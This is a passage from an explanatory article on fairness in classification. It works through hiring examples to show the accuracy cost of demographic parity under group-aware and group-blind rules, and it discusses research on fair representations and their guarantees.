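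If base rates differ, perfect measurement leaves a gap equal to the difference, which was 23 points for the mortgage lender. Better inputs also cannot correct bad labels, and they can make the resulting errors worse. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment on medical images in which researchers relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative, trained disease classifiers on these labels, and tested them on correct ones. When the images revealed little about the group, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the classifiers applied what they had learned from the correctly labelled group. Accuracy on the mislabelled group fell further when the images revealed the group clearly, because the classifiers could then learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

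### Group-specific cut-offs

Suppose the employer has to keep the two-bit test but may use each applicant's group. If a share b of group A passes, the employer can accept everyone in A who passes and match that rate in B by accepting its members at random with probability b.

The employer makes no errors in A. In B, it is right about the qualified people it accepts, a share b², and the unqualified people it rejects, a share (1 − b)². With groups of equal size,

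accuracy = ½ + ½[b² + (1 − b)²] = 1 − b(1 − b).

Without the constraint, it would reject all of B when b is below 1/2 and accept all of B when b is above 1/2.

| Base rate b | Accuracy, group-aware, no constraint | Accuracy, group-aware, parity | Accuracy, group-blind, parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

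At b = 0.5, parity does not reduce a group-aware employer's accuracy, because accepting a member of B is as likely to be right as rejecting one. At b = 0.3, parity reduces accuracy by 6 points. The employer now hires 30 of every 100 members of B and can expect 9 of those hires to be qualified and 21 to be unqualified.

The same reasoning gives the best group-aware rule for any input. Accepting someone with score c instead of rejecting them adds 1 − 2c expected errors. If A has the higher acceptance rate, the employer can close the gap by accepting more people just below B's cut-off, c_B, or rejecting more people just above A's cut-off, c_A. Narrowing the gap by a small amount in the first way adds (1 − q)(1 − 2c_B) errors per unit of gap, and in the second way q(2c_A − 1). Total errors are lowest when these two costs are equal. Calling the common cost t gives

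c_A = 1/2 + t/(2q),

c_B = 1/2 − t/(2(1 − q)).

The employer then increases t until the gap is small enough. The smaller group's cut-off moves further, because changing its acceptance rate affects fewer people. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that no rule that meets the same limit on the gap makes fewer errors, provided scores vary continuously. The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful statistical test for a fixed rate of false alarms.

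On the two-bit test with b = 0.3, t is 0.2, so the cut-offs are 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. Removing each point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, so removing all 30 points lowers it by 6 points.

Parity reduces accuracy much less when many people have scores near the cut-off. In the example with two groups of equal ability, the test's reliability is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, and "qualified" means having an ability above 1. Without a constraint, an employer who knows the groups accepts 13.2% of A and 7.9% of B. Under parity, it accepts 11.2% of each. The required test score rises from 1.25 to 1.36 for A and falls from 2 to 1.72 for B. The cut-offs on the probability of being qualified are then 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, and overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

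Removing half of this gap would reduce accuracy by about a quarter as much as removing all of it, because the first decisions to change are for people whose outcomes are close to 50/50. Zeng and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous one of the same size. An employer that can tolerate a small gap therefore avoids the reductions that lower accuracy most.

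Developers can also build these cut-offs into training. Zeng and colleagues resample each group, multiplying the number of positive examples by 1 minus the group's cut-off and the number of negative examples by the cut-off. An ordinary classifier trained on the resampled data, with a cut-off of 1/2, then makes the same decisions as the group-specific rule. For group B at b = 0.3, the 30 qualified and 70 unqualified people become 21 of each, which moves their score from 0.3 to 0.5. Making y independent of s in the training data would not be enough, since y is already independent of s in the two-bit example.

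### What random acceptance means for applicants

Members of B are exactly at their cut-off of 0.3, so a cut-off alone cannot produce an acceptance rate of 30%. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) shows that when many people share a score, the best rule under a parity constraint may have to accept some of them at random.

Everyone in group B then has the same chance of a job, qualified or not. At b = 0.3 that chance is 30%, whereas in A every qualified person gets a job and no unqualified person does. Parity equalises the groups' hiring rates but leaves the test as uninformative about B as before.

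A lottery still has some advantages over rejecting everyone in B. It gives the same chance to people the employer cannot tell apart, and its mistakes need not fall on the same people each time. If five employers use the same test and each draws lots separately, a member of B who applies to all five has an 83% chance of at least one offer. That chance is zero if all five reject everyone who fails. Breaking ties by surname or time of application could produce the same acceptance rate, but the same people might lose every time.

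The only reason the employer can give a rejected applicant is the draw, and anyone allowed to reapply can improve their odds by doing so, without becoming better qualified. Separate draws also make the acceptance rate vary widely in a small group. With ten applicants from B and a 30% chance for each, the rate has a standard deviation of 14 points, so the employer should instead draw exactly three names.

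### Group-blind rules with a parity constraint

An employer that cannot use s for individual decisions, perhaps because the law forbids it, can still use it in training. Zeng and colleagues show that the best group-blind rule replaces the two group-specific cut-offs with a cut-off that depends on the input:

accept when η(x) > 1/2 + (t/2)[π(x)/q − (1 − π(x))/(1 − q)],

where π(x) is the probability that someone with input x belongs to group A. The new cut-off is the average of the two groups' cut-offs, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each. Divol and Gaucher derive the same form for other weightings of the two kinds of error. Because the rule relies on a guess of the group, it may, as they point out, use features that are irrelevant to the target simply because they help predict the group.

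The two-bit test combined with the reference letter shows the consequences. Suppose b = q = 1/2 and the letter is right for 70% of applicants. Parity requires t = 0.5.

| Test and letter | Applicants | Share from A | η(x) | Cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, either letter | 50 | 100% | 1 | 1 | Accept 35 |
| Fail, favourable letter | 65 | 23% | 0.54 | 0.23 | Accept |
| Fail, unfavourable letter | 85 | 41% | 0.18 | 0.41 | Reject |

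The employer accepts 50 people from each group and classifies 70% of applicants correctly, compared with 77.5% without the parity constraint. It turns away 15 members of A whom it knows to be qualified and accepts all 15 members of A who failed the test but had a favourable letter, though none of them is qualified. Hiring on the letter alone is one way to carry out this rule and gives the same accuracy, so no group-blind rule that satisfies parity is more accurate than one that ignores the test.

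An employer who knows the groups would use the test for A and the letter for B. This rule classifies 85% of applicants correctly and accepts half of each group without any constraint. The exact match in acceptance rates depends on the base rate of 1/2, since the letter is favourable for exactly half of B. Under parity, forbidding the use of s therefore lowers this employer's accuracy by 15 points.

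Divol and Gaucher prove that a group-blind score usually cannot satisfy parity without reordering people within a group. This holds whenever η violates parity and no input reveals the group with certainty. Suppose a group-blind score satisfied parity and ranked the members of each group in the same order as η. Within each group, η would then be an increasing function of the score. This function would be the same for both groups, because the score has the same distribution in both and every input can occur in either. η would therefore also have the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that it violates parity.

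For yes-or-no decisions, they find one exception, which occurs when the best constrained rule only adds people to those the unconstrained rule accepts, or only removes people. If it does both, someone loses a place while a person from the same group with a lower η gains one. Group-specific cut-offs never cause this, because they keep the order of scores within each group.

A group-blind constraint can also make decisions inconsistent across standards. Divol and Gaucher show that the best fair rule may reject someone under a lenient standard but accept them under a stricter one, even though it accepts fewer people overall under the stricter standard. This cannot happen with an ordinary cut-off on a fixed score.

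### Several sensitive attributes

Parity for each attribute separately does not imply parity for their combinations. An employer might accept every man in group A and every woman in group B, but nobody else. If the four combinations of sex and group are equally common, it accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of A and half of B.

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derive the best rules for both separate and combined attributes. For combinations, they treat each one as its own group. Their rule for demographic parity can be written as

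accept when η(x) > c + Σ_m d_m P(S = m | x),

where c is the ordinary cut-off and d_m is the adjustment for group m. Weighted by group size, the adjustments average zero. If the employer may use the group, it applies that group's adjustment directly. Otherwise it uses the average of the adjustments, weighted by the probability of belonging to each group.

Enforcing parity across more attributes makes each group smaller. For example, two sexes, five ethnic groups and two age bands make 20 combinations. If 2,000 applicants are spread evenly across them, each combination has 100 people, and an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A group-blind rule also requires estimating the probability of every combination for each input. In experiments on the Adult and COMPAS datasets with sex and race, the performance gap between group-aware and group-blind methods was larger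 on COMPAS, which Yang and colleagues attribute to that dataset's smaller size.

They also analyse limits on the ratio of acceptance rates, but they compare each group's rate with the overall rate, whereas the four-fifths rule compares it with the highest group's rate. By their measure, the employer who accepts 60% of A and 40% of B has a ratio of 40/50 = 0.8 instead of 0.67.

### Why equal base rates do not make parity free

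Any rule that satisfies parity obeys the error bound from *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*:

e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − b_B|.

If a developer permits a gap of g, the right-hand side falls by g. When base rates are equal, the right-hand side is zero even if the developer requires exact parity, because an error-free classifier would satisfy parity.

The cost of parity, however, is the difference in error between the best fair classifier and the best unconstrained classifier for the same input. At b = 0.3, the unconstrained group-aware employer has error rates of 0% in A and 30% in B, while under parity the rates are 0% and 42%. The sum rises from 0.30 to 0.42 because parity changes decisions about people whose qualifications the employer cannot see, even though the bound stays at zero.

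Enforcing parity does not always reduce accuracy when base rates differ. If 80% of A and 60% of B are qualified and the employer has no useful information, the most accurate rule accepts everyone, which already satisfies parity. The groups' error rates add up to 60%, well above the bound of 20%, but none of that error comes from enforcing parity.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* suggests accuracy parity, or equal error rates across groups, as an alternative when base rates differ, because an error-free classifier satisfies it. However, accuracy parity does not ensure demographic parity. In the hiring case, the employer's original test misclassifies 20% of each group, so it satisfies accuracy parity but still has a demographic parity gap of 20 points.

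### The argument that fair representations are futile

Making a representation independent of s lets a developer enforce parity once, before anyone chooses a classifier. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) that this is futile if the goal is to predict well on data from the same distribution as the training data.

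They divide the input into X_Z, features caused by the condition to be predicted, and X_A, features caused by the sensitive attribute. They call data unbiased if X_A adds nothing to the prediction of y once X_Z is known. Entangled features, unequal base rates and different labelling standards can each make data biased in this sense. A fair representation is "effective" if it removes group information that ordinary training would keep, and "harmless" if it keeps all the information the input contains about the target.

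The argument has three steps:

1. Ordinary training keeps only features that help predict y. It therefore keeps X_A only if the training data are biased, so an effective method needs biased training data.
2. A fair representation cannot use X_A. It therefore loses nothing only if the test data are unbiased, so a harmless method needs unbiased test data.
3. If training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once. No method is then both effective and harmless.

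The first step assumes that an ordinary model has enough data and capacity to ignore irrelevant features. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that with too little training data, removing group information might help by keeping a model from learning accidental patterns.

The second step assumes that anything computed from X_A depends on the group, which is not always true. In Lechner and Ben-David's example, the exclusive OR of a coin toss and s is partly caused by s but independent of it. The conclusion still holds without this step. As with disentangling, a representation that keeps all the information about y determines η(x), so it can be independent of s only if the unconstrained score already satisfied parity. A fair representation therefore either is unnecessary or loses information about y.

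A representation can lose information without reducing accuracy. For example, in the two-bit test with b = q = 1/2, a representation that uses s can store the test result for members of A and a coin toss for members of B. It then equals 1 for half of each group and reveals nothing about s. Together, the test and the group contain 0.5 bits of information about qualification (one bit is what someone learns from seeing a fair coin land), while the representation contains only 0.19 bits. Yet the best classifier is right 75% of the time with either one. The representation loses information about which people the employer can judge with certainty, which matters to an employer who uses the scores themselves or a different cut-off.

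"Futile" also refers only to predictive performance. A developer who wants parity for its own sake still gets it, and the theorem does not quantify the resulting loss of accuracy.

Jones and colleagues tested the argument on five medical image datasets, using eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarial training to remove group information lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups for every combination. The losses were largest where the group was hardest to predict from the image. The researchers suggest that group information may be more tightly entangled with signs of disease in those images.

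The theorem doesn't settle whether fair representations help when the training data are biased but the data in use are not. To test this, the researchers biased one group's training data and left the test data unaltered. When they blurred the images of half of that group's positive cases, removing group information improved accuracy for the group, but only where the images clearly revealed group membership. It helped little when they instead dropped cases or changed labels. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of bias the training data contain and have reason to expect that it will be absent in use.

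### Guarantees for fair representations

A representation that appears independent of s in the training data may still reveal it in new data. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer choose a maximum parity gap, ε, and a permitted failure probability, δ. With ε = 0.08 and δ = 0.1, for example, at most 10% of training runs should produce a representation that allows some classifier a gap above 8 percentage points.

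The method, FRG, first learns a representation on one part of the data. It then trains an adversary, a classifier that predicts s from that representation. Since the parity gap is proportional to the covariance between ŷ and s, the classifier with the largest gap is the one whose predictions covary most with s, whatever task the representation is later used for.

FRG next measures the adversary's gap on held-out data and calculates a confidence interval for it. If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, FRG returns the representation. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. It does not try more representations on the same data, because one would eventually pass by luck.

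Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six earlier methods on Adult, Californian income data and health records, training each method 20 times per setting with δ = 0.1. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned a solution in at least 90%. The other methods either exceeded the limit more often than permitted or predicted less accurately. Twenty runs are few for checking such a guarantee. Even if no run exceeded the limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

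The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice FRG trains a neural network that may not come close. A weak adversary would make a representation look safer than it is. This risk is real, since the adversarially trained X-ray model that Parikh and colleagues studied still let other networks predict sex almost perfectly.

The guarantee also requires new people to come from the same distribution as the held-out sample. It does not depend on the labels, so it still holds if the later task or its base rates change, as long as the distribution of inputs and groups stays the same. If the mix of applicants changes, the developer has to run the test again.

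Protecting against every possible classifier can greatly reduce accuracy. On the two-bit test with b = q = 1/2, any rule that uses only x has an accuracy of 0.5 plus half the gap. A representation computed from x alone that limits the gap to 8 points therefore limits accuracy to 54%. FRG can avoid this loss because its encoder, the network that computes the representation, also receives s. The encoder could learn to store the test result for A and a coin toss for B, which allows 75% accuracy with no gap. However, the prediction for a qualified member of B would still depend on the toss.
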